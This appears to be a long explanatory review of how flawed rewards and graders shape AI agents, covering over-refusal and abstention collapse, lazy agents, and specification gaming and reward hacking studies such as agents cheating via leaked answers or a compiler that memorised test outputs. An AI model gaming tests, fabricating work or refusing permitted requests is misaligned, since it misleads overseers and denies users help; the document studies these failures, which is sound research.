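The formula requires only that the margin $\varepsilon$ be positive, so the developer has to decide how large to make it. It should at least exceed the variation between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one set of 15 retail tasks with the same model and scaffold, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.87, so a margin of a few points on a test that small could easily be due to run-to-run variation.

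The result also depends on the reference agent. With the GPT-4o agent as the reference, the τ-bench airline score fails the check, because the idle agent's 0.38 is higher than the GPT-4o agent's 0.35. If a newer agent scored 0.70, the same metric would pass with any margin up to 0.32, although an idle agent would still pass 38% of the tasks. A metric can therefore start to pass the check because agents improved, even though nobody fixed the metric. A weak reference agent can cause the opposite error. A beginner that crashes on one trip in five scores below a parked robot even under a sound reward, so the developer would wrongly reject the reward.

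Developers can avoid part of this problem by reporting the score of an agent that does nothing for each group of tasks. In τ-bench, that agent would score 100% on the impossible tasks and close to zero on the rest, whichever reference agent the developers used.

### Moving the zero point

Another approach is to rescale the score so that uninformative answers score zero. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called BOTTLED. An agent receives millions of unlabelled items and must return an answer for each one within ten hours, using a limited number of model calls. If an answer is missing, the grader fills in a fallback that contains no information about the item. An agent that delivers nothing therefore gets the same score as one that submits the fallback answers.

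For each task, let $s$ be the agent's score, $b$ the score of the fallback answers and $a$ the score of perfect answers. The agent's gain is

$$r = \frac{s - b}{a - b}.$$

The gain is 0 for fallback answers, 1 for perfect answers, and negative for an agent that does worse than the fallback. With the idle agent as the baseline, the GPT-4o agent's gain on the τ-bench airline tasks is $(35-38)/(100-38)$, or about −0.05.

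On a single task, this rescaling never changes which of two agents ranks higher. It can change the ranking when a benchmark averages several tasks, because the fallback scores differ between tasks. BOTTLED has three tasks: extracting facts from product listings, judging whether a product matches a search, and detecting text written by a language model. The detection score is the chance that the agent rates a random machine-written document higher than a random human-written one, with ties counting half, so an agent that gives every document the same rating scores 0.5. The table shows three of the ten models tested, with a plain average calculated from the published scores.

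| Model | Product facts | Search matches | Text detection | Plain average | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.161 | 0.415 | 0.710 | 0.429 | 0.284 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.278 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.061 |

GLM 5.3 has a higher plain average than Qwen 3.8 Flash, but Qwen has a slightly higher gain. More than a third of GLM's plain total comes from text detection, where it did barely better than a constant answer. The difference in gain is tiny, and each model had only two runs per task, so it isn't evidence that Qwen is better. The plain average is more clearly misleading for GPT 5.6 Sol. It is 0.294, but the model's average gain is a third of its score on product facts, which means it gained essentially nothing on the other two tasks.

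The correction removes credit only for the trivial answer that the designer chose. For the product-fact items, this fallback is an empty string. But in about 37% of these items, the listing doesn't contain the fact, and the correct response is a special "no value" marker. If correct "no value" responses count towards the score, an agent that always gave this response could show a gain without reading any listings. Designers therefore have to try several trivial strategies and use the highest-scoring one as the baseline.

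### Useless work that passes

Testing a benchmark with an idle agent won't reveal whether an agent can pass by doing useless work. According to Zhu and colleagues, 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks require a piece of text copied exactly from the database, and the grader only checks whether the reply contains it. An agent that sends the customer the entire database passes these tasks. It also passes the impossible tasks if it changes nothing, which brings its airline score to 40%.

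In ComtradeBench, a benchmark created by some of the researchers who tested τ-bench, the agent must download trade records, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Zhang and colleagues gave its original grader three submissions, each with a tidy log and a consistent description of its contents. Correct and invented records both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. The grader passes the degenerate-agent check with any required margin up to 0.339, the gap between the correct and empty submissions, but the check would not have detected that invented records scored as high as correct ones.

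The grader gave these scores because it compared the data with the agent's description of it, not with the true records. An empty file described as having zero rows matches its description. In another test, Zhang and colleagues attached a contradictory description to correct data, which lowered the score by 0.398. Correct data with a contradictory description therefore scored lower than an empty file with a matching one. A second check, using plausible but false work, would have found the fault.

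Harmless activity can also look like success. In CVE-Bench, agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. For one type of attack, an early version of the grader counted a SLEEP command in the database log as success, even if the command never ran. Agents could pass by adding the command anywhere in a query, which raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Testing the grader with an idle agent would not have revealed this flaw, because an idle agent adds no commands and would have failed. Some agents tamper with the tests themselves, which an idle agent also wouldn't do.

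The check also fails to detect graders that reject good work. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. The idle agent would still have scored below a working one as long as enough other tasks functioned.

### When the score decides what happens next

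A benchmark score can do harm only when somebody uses it to choose a model, revise a prompt or train an agent, because each of these uses favours whatever scores well. The evidence of harm is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

The airline result shows that an idle agent can rank above a working one. Nobody would deploy an agent that never replies, but a company might choose one that refuses too often. Suppose agent A passes 36 of the 38 impossible tasks and 10 of the 62 possible ones, while agent B passes 20 of the impossible tasks and 24 of the possible ones. Agent A scores higher, 46 to 44, although it helps fewer than half as many customers. An airline might still prefer agent A, because agent B mishandles 18 requests that it should have refused. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would let the airline decide for itself.

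Real models differ in how much they get done. Grynets and colleagues tested an agent that handles office tasks, such as creating support tickets and sending emails. It made between 0.5 and 1.8 actual changes per run on average, depending on the model. A metric that rewarded inaction could rank the less active models higher, though the study includes no case of a company choosing a model this way.

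Grynets and colleagues provide some direct evidence for prompts. Two versions of the migration prompt they used differed in how much code the agent put inside functions, where PostgreSQL accepted it unchecked. They infer that an automatic loop aiming for acceptance would have learned to put code there, but they didn't run one. In another case, they taught the agent how Oracle handles a query that finds no data, and two translations that had silently returned nothing began to raise the same error as Oracle. Fewer translations were accepted as a result, so a loop that kept only changes that raised acceptance would have discarded the better prompt.

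The clearest example of an automated process selecting an empty output is GenProg, a program-repair system that used evolution. Its tests checked only that the output was sorted, so it returned an empty list. None of the five studies described here trained a language model on a score that an idle agent could earn, so the effect of such training is an inference from the arithmetic.

Suppose a developer rewards an agent with 1 point for each airline task it passes, and the agent can't yet tell possible requests from impossible ones. If it never acts, it averages 0.38. If it attempts everything, completes a possible request with probability $u$ and makes a forbidden change on an impossible one with probability $h$, it averages

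$$0.62u + 0.38(1-h).$$

Attempting everything scores higher than staying idle only if $u$ is greater than about $0.61h$. For this to hold, an agent that always makes the forbidden change must complete more than about 61% of the possible requests. With the retail proportions, the threshold is about 6%.

An agent that learned to check the rules first could pass every task, so inaction isn't the best policy under this reward. Inaction could still become a local optimum for an agent that starts out unskilled, like the parked robot on an ordinary street. A modern language model may already be above the threshold when training begins, or may read the fare rules from the first attempt. In either case, the reward would favour doing the work.

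## Do language models learn to refuse, abstain or stop early for the same reason?

A language model always outputs some text, but it can still leave a task undone by refusing a request, answering "I don't know", failing to call a tool that the task needs, or ending its work early. These behaviours have different causes, even though they look similar. Human raters once rewarded refusals directly. Penalties for wrong answers have led some models to abstain even on questions they could answer. In the best-documented case of low effort, the researchers attribute the problem to a detail of the training formula. Models also imitate refusals in the examples they learn from, and some refusals come from separate filters rather than from the model's training.

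### How a response earns a reward

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it to imitate example responses. They usually finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response and receives a reward. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's judgements of which response is better. It may also come from a rule, such as one that checks whether the final answer matches a known one. Most setups add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

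Several of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely, even if their rewards were low. For example, if "I don't know" earns zero and the other responses are wrong and lose a point each, training makes "I don't know" more likely.

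### Raters who preferred evasive answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and found a tension between the two. Their later paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

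The raters' preference for evasive replies is a clear case of a reward for inaction. Harmlessness on its own works like a safety property, and *Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. The preference doesn't fully explain why the evasiveness carried over to the rest of a conversation, where it may not have been rewarded. The model seems to have generalised too widely from the replies that were rewarded.

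Bai and colleagues responded by training a new assistant to engage with the user and explain its objections while still declining unethical requests. Other developers have written similar requirements into their scoring rules. The annotation guidance in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) gives a rejection 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a meaningful next step or tries to reduce harm. A bare rejection does no harm in the ordinary sense, so the guidance in effect redefines harmlessness to stop such rejections from scoring well.

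### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI later changed the reward itself. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in wording could reverse that decision. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a request for the same information that was worded slightly more suspiciously.

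Their alternative scores the response instead of the request. One reward model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a bare refusal has a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1, giving it a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative might have a helpfulness score of 0.6, giving it a reward of 0.6. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

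Under this formula, the reward is never negative, so no attempt can score below a completely useless reply. The delivery robot, by contrast, scored 100 points less for crashing than for parking. Without such a penalty, the formula deters unsafe answers less. For example, a fully helpful answer with an even chance of scoring 0 or 1 for safety averages 0.5, which beats an answer that is certain to be safe but scores 0.4 for helpfulness.

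To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used safe completions or refusals. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest.

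In automatic grading of a wider set of about 9,000 prompts, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition, so a model trained to avoid bare refusals was bound to score well. The human comparison is better evidence, because the reviewers used their own judgement and didn't see OpenAI's policy. However, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests for illicit help.

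### How often models refuse harmless requests

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes the move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives as a growing line of research. Whether models now refuse too much depends on the test. XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, uses 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused 0.4% to 2.8% of these prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless requests. Developers may have fixed the known cases without fixing the general tendency to over-refuse.

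A refusal can also come from a filter rather than the model. The same paper separates three layers: a classifier the provider runs to filter requests, the refusal the model writes, and a filter on the finished output. On the OR-Bench-Hard test, the request filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The request filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal, and changing the model's reward would not affect that part.

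*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider spread in biology, with refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. The benchmark has 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in sets of three that keep the task the same and change only the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that the cause was the provider's access path and not each model's reasoning. In a smaller test, rewording the general instructions changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other models tested by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

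A refusal rate can't distinguish a careful model from an idle one. Weidener and colleagues therefore also report Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. The researchers work for a company that has an interest in such tools, and language models did the grading, but the scores vary so much that grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the spread.

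Imitation probably contributes too. Weidener and colleagues cite an audit by von Recum and colleagues, which found that the kinds of refusal in a model's training data correlate strongly with its behaviour in use. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because a developer who includes many refusals among the examples may also reward them more. We know that raters rewarded evasiveness in the 2022 assistant, but outsiders can't tell how much of the refusal they see in the models of 2026 comes from the filters, the examples or the reward.

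### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Abstention is easier to analyse, because researchers have published the rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects

$$p - k(1-p)$$

from answering, so answering beats abstaining only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 1$, the threshold is 50%. A model that is right 40% of the time, and can't tell which of its answers are right, averages −0.2 if it answers everything and 0 if it always abstains. Always abstaining is then its best policy, just as parking is on the crowded street.

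Always abstaining is no longer the best policy if the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose it is right on 70% of the questions in one half and 10% in the other, which still averages 40%. If it answers only the easier half, it gains 0.4 points on each of those questions, or an average of 0.2 points across all questions.

Most tests reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that the usual grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In the formula above, $k$ is then zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than a model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at gave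 no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that this grading is one reason models continue to state falsehoods with confidence after training.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the required confidence $t$ in each question and setting the penalty for an error to $t/(1-t)$. The penalty is then 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This rule is right for a test-taker that already knows how likely it is to be correct, but a model in training has to learn this while the penalties are already changing its behaviour.

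### Models that learned to abstain too much

Several research groups have trained models with three-valued rewards of this kind. The standard version, from the TruthRL method, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TIAR* (2026) shows that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the training questions are.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared this reward with a two-valued one that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The last column below shows correct answers minus errors per 100 questions, which is what each model would earn under the three-valued reward.

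| Model and training | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Three-valued score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
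| Qwen, three-valued reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention in both models, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The three-valued reward raised abstention to 53.6% in Llama and 83.0% in Qwen, and both models gave fewer correct answers than before training.

Gao and colleagues regard this as excessive caution, but the last column suggests that Llama and Qwen should be judged differently. Llama scores higher on the three-valued reward when trained with their method, KARL, than when trained on that reward directly. Direct training therefore missed a better policy, so Llama's extra abstention is at least partly a failure of learning. Qwen scores higher with direct training than with KARL, so a designer who dislikes the resulting 83% abstention should first reconsider the penalty.

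In training runs with a batch size of 64, the three-valued reward quickly led the model to abstain on every question, and learning stopped. Always abstaining scores zero, less than either finished model in the table, so the reward did not favour this outcome.

Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to questions for which no sampled answer is correct. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. Such groups always make abstaining more likely, and they outnumber the other groups that affect how often the model abstains. Once all eight responses are abstentions, they all get the same reward, so the model gets no signal that a correct answer would have scored better.

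KARL avoids this trap by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the two-valued reward, which gives the model no reason to prefer an abstention to an error. The other half use a conditional reward, which rewards abstention only if no response in the group was correct and penalises it otherwise. The second stage uses the conditional reward for every question. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-valued reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

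### Silence on questions the model could answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, tested whether a collapsed model has lost its knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. They measured how likely the model was to answer each of 500 held-out easy questions. The median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

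In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else unchanged. The median probability stayed at 1.000. This showed that the model had learned from the hard questions that answering loses points, and had generalized this to easy questions.

Their mathematics explains why the penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent this. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers, and let $v$ be the internal number that sets it, so that a lower $v$ means a lower $a$. If each question had its own $v$, training would change it at the rate

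$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,p - k(1-p) - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull back towards it. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward signal and that pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half of the time and about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so both forces are then about 30 times weaker. With a separate $v$ for each question and a weak pull, the model would still end up close to the correct threshold. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so the hard ones can lower $v$ for the easy ones until it barely moves.

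The developer may not notice that the model has stopped answering, because the average reward rises as it would in successful training. A model that loses 0.2 points per question on average when it answers everything improves to zero by answering nothing.

The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell by step 10 and stayed near one in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and the median returned to 1.0. Learning had become very slow but hadn't stopped, so a developer with a normal budget might have ended training before the recovery.

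Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, and their model had to begin with a designated "answer" or "refuse" word. They haven't tested refusals in free text. They note that TruthRL and *TIAR* reported fewer errors without runaway abstention, and suggest that answering every training question may not have lost points in those cases. The figures from Gao and colleagues fit this explanation, because both of their models began with negative scores.

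Small differences in the training code may also matter. In its version of TruthRL, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) ignores any group that doesn't contain both a correct and an incorrect response, which removes the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. It also tests abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Three-valued rewards can therefore lead to constant abstention under certain conditions, but they usually don't.

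GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If 15 of 16 responses are abstentions and the other is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer a score of about −3.9, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. A designer who chose 9 wanted the model to answer only when it was 90% confident, but in this situation the training favours answering whenever its confidence is above 50%.

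### Other ways to learn abstention

Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every question and report its confidence, and leaving the decision to abstain until after training. A common way to reward honest confidence is the Brier score, $1 - (Y - c)^2$, where $c$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this score again rewards inaction, because a model that always writes nonsense and reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1, while a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79. Che and colleagues therefore add a separate reward for correct answers, and show that it must be worth more than 1 point to favour accuracy on every question.

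Models can also learn to abstain too often without any reward. Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which replaces the answers to uncertain training questions with "I don't know" and trains the model to imitate the result. Llama then abstained on 87.8% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Before this training, it had abstained on 0.3% of them and answered 81.7% correctly. R-Tuning involved no reinforcement learning, so the excess abstention came from imitation rather than from penalties in a reward function.

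The same calculation applies to quitting halfway through a problem as to abstaining at the start. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can stop at any point in its reasoning and collect a fixed reward greater than 0 and at most 1. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and quitting earns 0.3, the model should quit once its chance of success falls below 30%. If quitting earned 1, no answer could earn more, so the best policy would be to stop immediately.

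### Penalties on tools and length

Some developers also deduct points for long responses or for each tool call to discourage waste. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty on tool calls early in training may produce a model that avoids tools instead of learning when they help.

The reasoning is the same as for the beginner robot. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each search loses 0.05, and a question needs three searches. Searching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. A model that has just started to use the search tool might gain only 10 percentage points, so it would learn to stop searching before it got the practice that might raise the gain to 40. A penalty on length has a similar effect, because it penalizes the words used to check an answer as well as rambling.

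The evidence that such penalties have made models skip necessary work is much thinner than the evidence on abstention. *Learning When Not to Act* warns of this risk but doesn't measure it. Reinforcement learning can also increase tool use when tools help. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on a number puzzle called Countdown raised the average number of working tool calls per attempt from below one to about one, and accuracy also improved.

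Some reward designs avoid penalizing tool calls that the task needs. For a task that requires four calls, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows six before any penalty applies. *MATCH* (2026) deducts a fixed amount when a required call is missing, so doing nothing no longer avoids a penalty. Its reward has no extra penalty for unnecessary calls, and its reinforcement learning uses only examples that need a tool, so a model trained this way is more likely to call tools too often than too rarely.

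### Partners that stop contributing

The clearest study of low effort is *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It examines ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematical problem and another carries out the steps. Both agents are copies of the same Qwen2.5 model with different instructions, and they share a reward that depends only on the final answer.

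After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one step at a time and recorded how much the next step changed. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

The effect on results was smaller. Training lowered the 7-billion-parameter system's score on MATH500 from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems out of 500, but raised its average over seven tests from 50.2 to 52.0. The pair still did worse than a single agent trained on its own, which averaged 55.1.

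In earlier multi-agent research, a lazy agent became inactive because its unskilled attempts lowered the shared reward. Zhang and colleagues propose a different cause for laziness in ReMA, whose training formula divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one both end in a correct answer, each turn in the short one gets three times the weight. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so each turn in the successful ones had more influence on the model.

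This explanation is incomplete. When both conversations fail, the formula penalises a short one more than a long one, because it multiplies the penalty per turn by the same larger weight. Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite. The division therefore favours short successes but discourages short failures, and its net effect depends on how often each occurs.

The experiments still support part of the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues removed the division, added a reward for steps that influenced later ones, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The average rose to 58.4. Restoring the division lowered the score on all four tests with a reported comparison. The score fell from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of Olympiad problems and from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME24, a difference of two problems out of 30. Removing the reward for influence lowered scores slightly more on three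 of the four tests and by the same amount on AIME24. The formula was probably one cause of the laziness, and another was probably the shared reward, which gave both agents the same amount whoever did the work.

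## Do more capable agents game their specifications more?

Several of the language models that learned to abstain too much were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A more capable model might game its specification more, because it is better at finding whatever scores well. It might also do so less, because it has a better grasp of what the designer wanted. These arguments concern different factors in one product:

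$$P(\text{games}) = P(\text{finds a loophole}) \times P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{finds it}).$$

More capable agents should find more loopholes, because an agent that can read a grader's code or search a file system will come across some that a weaker agent would miss. They may use a smaller share of the loopholes they find if they understand the designer's intention and act on it. An agent that finds 90% of the loopholes and uses 20% of those has the same 18% exploit rate as one that finds 20% and uses 90%. Capability also makes honest work easier, so a given loophole saves the agent less effort.

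Understanding the intention is not enough to lower the second factor. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code during METR's tests. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users didn't want it. A model that can describe the intended behaviour still has to be trained to follow it, and rewarding it for exploiting a loophole trains it to do the opposite.

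### A traffic controller that held cars back

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, the length of their training, how finely they could adjust their actions and how accurately they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

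Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, but those with networks above a certain size stopped cars on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down.

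Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 25 metres per second. If it never merges, the other 20 continue at 30 and the average across all 21 is 28.6. The proxy is therefore higher when the car stays where it is, even though it never finishes its journey. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem.

These controllers had no information about the purpose of a road, so the experiment tests only the first factor. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people want, so they are a better test of the second.

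### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a salesperson can reach a quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a data-entry clerk has to summarise an article from a file that is empty. In two others, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong. The rest involve customer service, sorting email and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Every model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

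They then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170% (a 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%). The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning used coding and mathematics problems, so the models may have carried over behavior learned in training.

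Some of the increase came from competence alone. Models without the extra training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model can't invent a summary of the empty file if it never reaches that file. Letting models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

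Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a larger figure for reinforcement learning. He tested 13 models on multi-step work with data, logs and code. The files an agent could read sometimes included the answers or the checking script. DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuned mainly on example responses, took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

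This comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because the rest of the training also differed. V3 was trained on examples that may have taught it to work honestly, and R1-Zero had no such examples. The figures for separate kinds of task also need caution. Ten instances of a six-step task give 60 scored steps, so a single shortcut would be 1.7%, yet V3's rates for the four kinds of task lie between 0.4% and 0.8%. The rates must come from more runs or some form of weighting. The 13-point difference between the models is unlikely to depend on this.

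Across all 13 models, capability was a poor predictor of cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and took no shortcuts in the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 was almost as successful, at 87.9%, but took shortcuts in 11.8% of runs.

All 13 models exploited loopholes more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman wrote versions of the tasks with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes, which raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. People tend to give more capable agents harder work, so cheating could stay common even if each new model cheated less on any given task.

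### Weaker models with larger gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite relationship with capability, using a different measure. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to write a whole program, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, and the measure of gaming is the difference between the two pass rates:

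$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

All the models did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but those that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results. In a typical failure, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. The result fits the broad definition of specification gaming, but the cause was often a lack of skill, so better programmers would be expected to have less of this problem.

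Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how stronger optimisation can worsen results. An agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because it kept only the version that scored best on the visible tests.

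Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. The 90th-percentile gap was also about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Newer agents find more clues and use more of them

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both factors. In most of its ten categories, an agent gets an assignment that clearly calls for its own work, such as designing a protein for a manager who is assessing its ability. The accompanying files contain a clue that leads to somebody else's answer. Opening that answer counts as cheating, but merely noticing the clue does not. The average cheating rates of nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

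The researchers also compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer agents on 69 matched examples from four tasks. The newer agents found more of the clues and were more likely to cheat once they found one, which is the reverse of what better understanding should produce.

The results for individual tasks are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of runs with cheating for each older model and a newer one from the same company. It covers all the examples the researchers ran, and the newer models' figures in the first row also include some visual puzzles.

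| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph | 95 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Creative writing | 95 | 35 | 53 | 100 |
| Protein design | 5 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Work for a client | 30 | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| Average | 56 | 63 | 14 | 85 |

The increase in cheating is very large for Google's models and small for OpenAI's, whose cheating at creative writing fell by 60 points. Two older models are also weak evidence for a trend.

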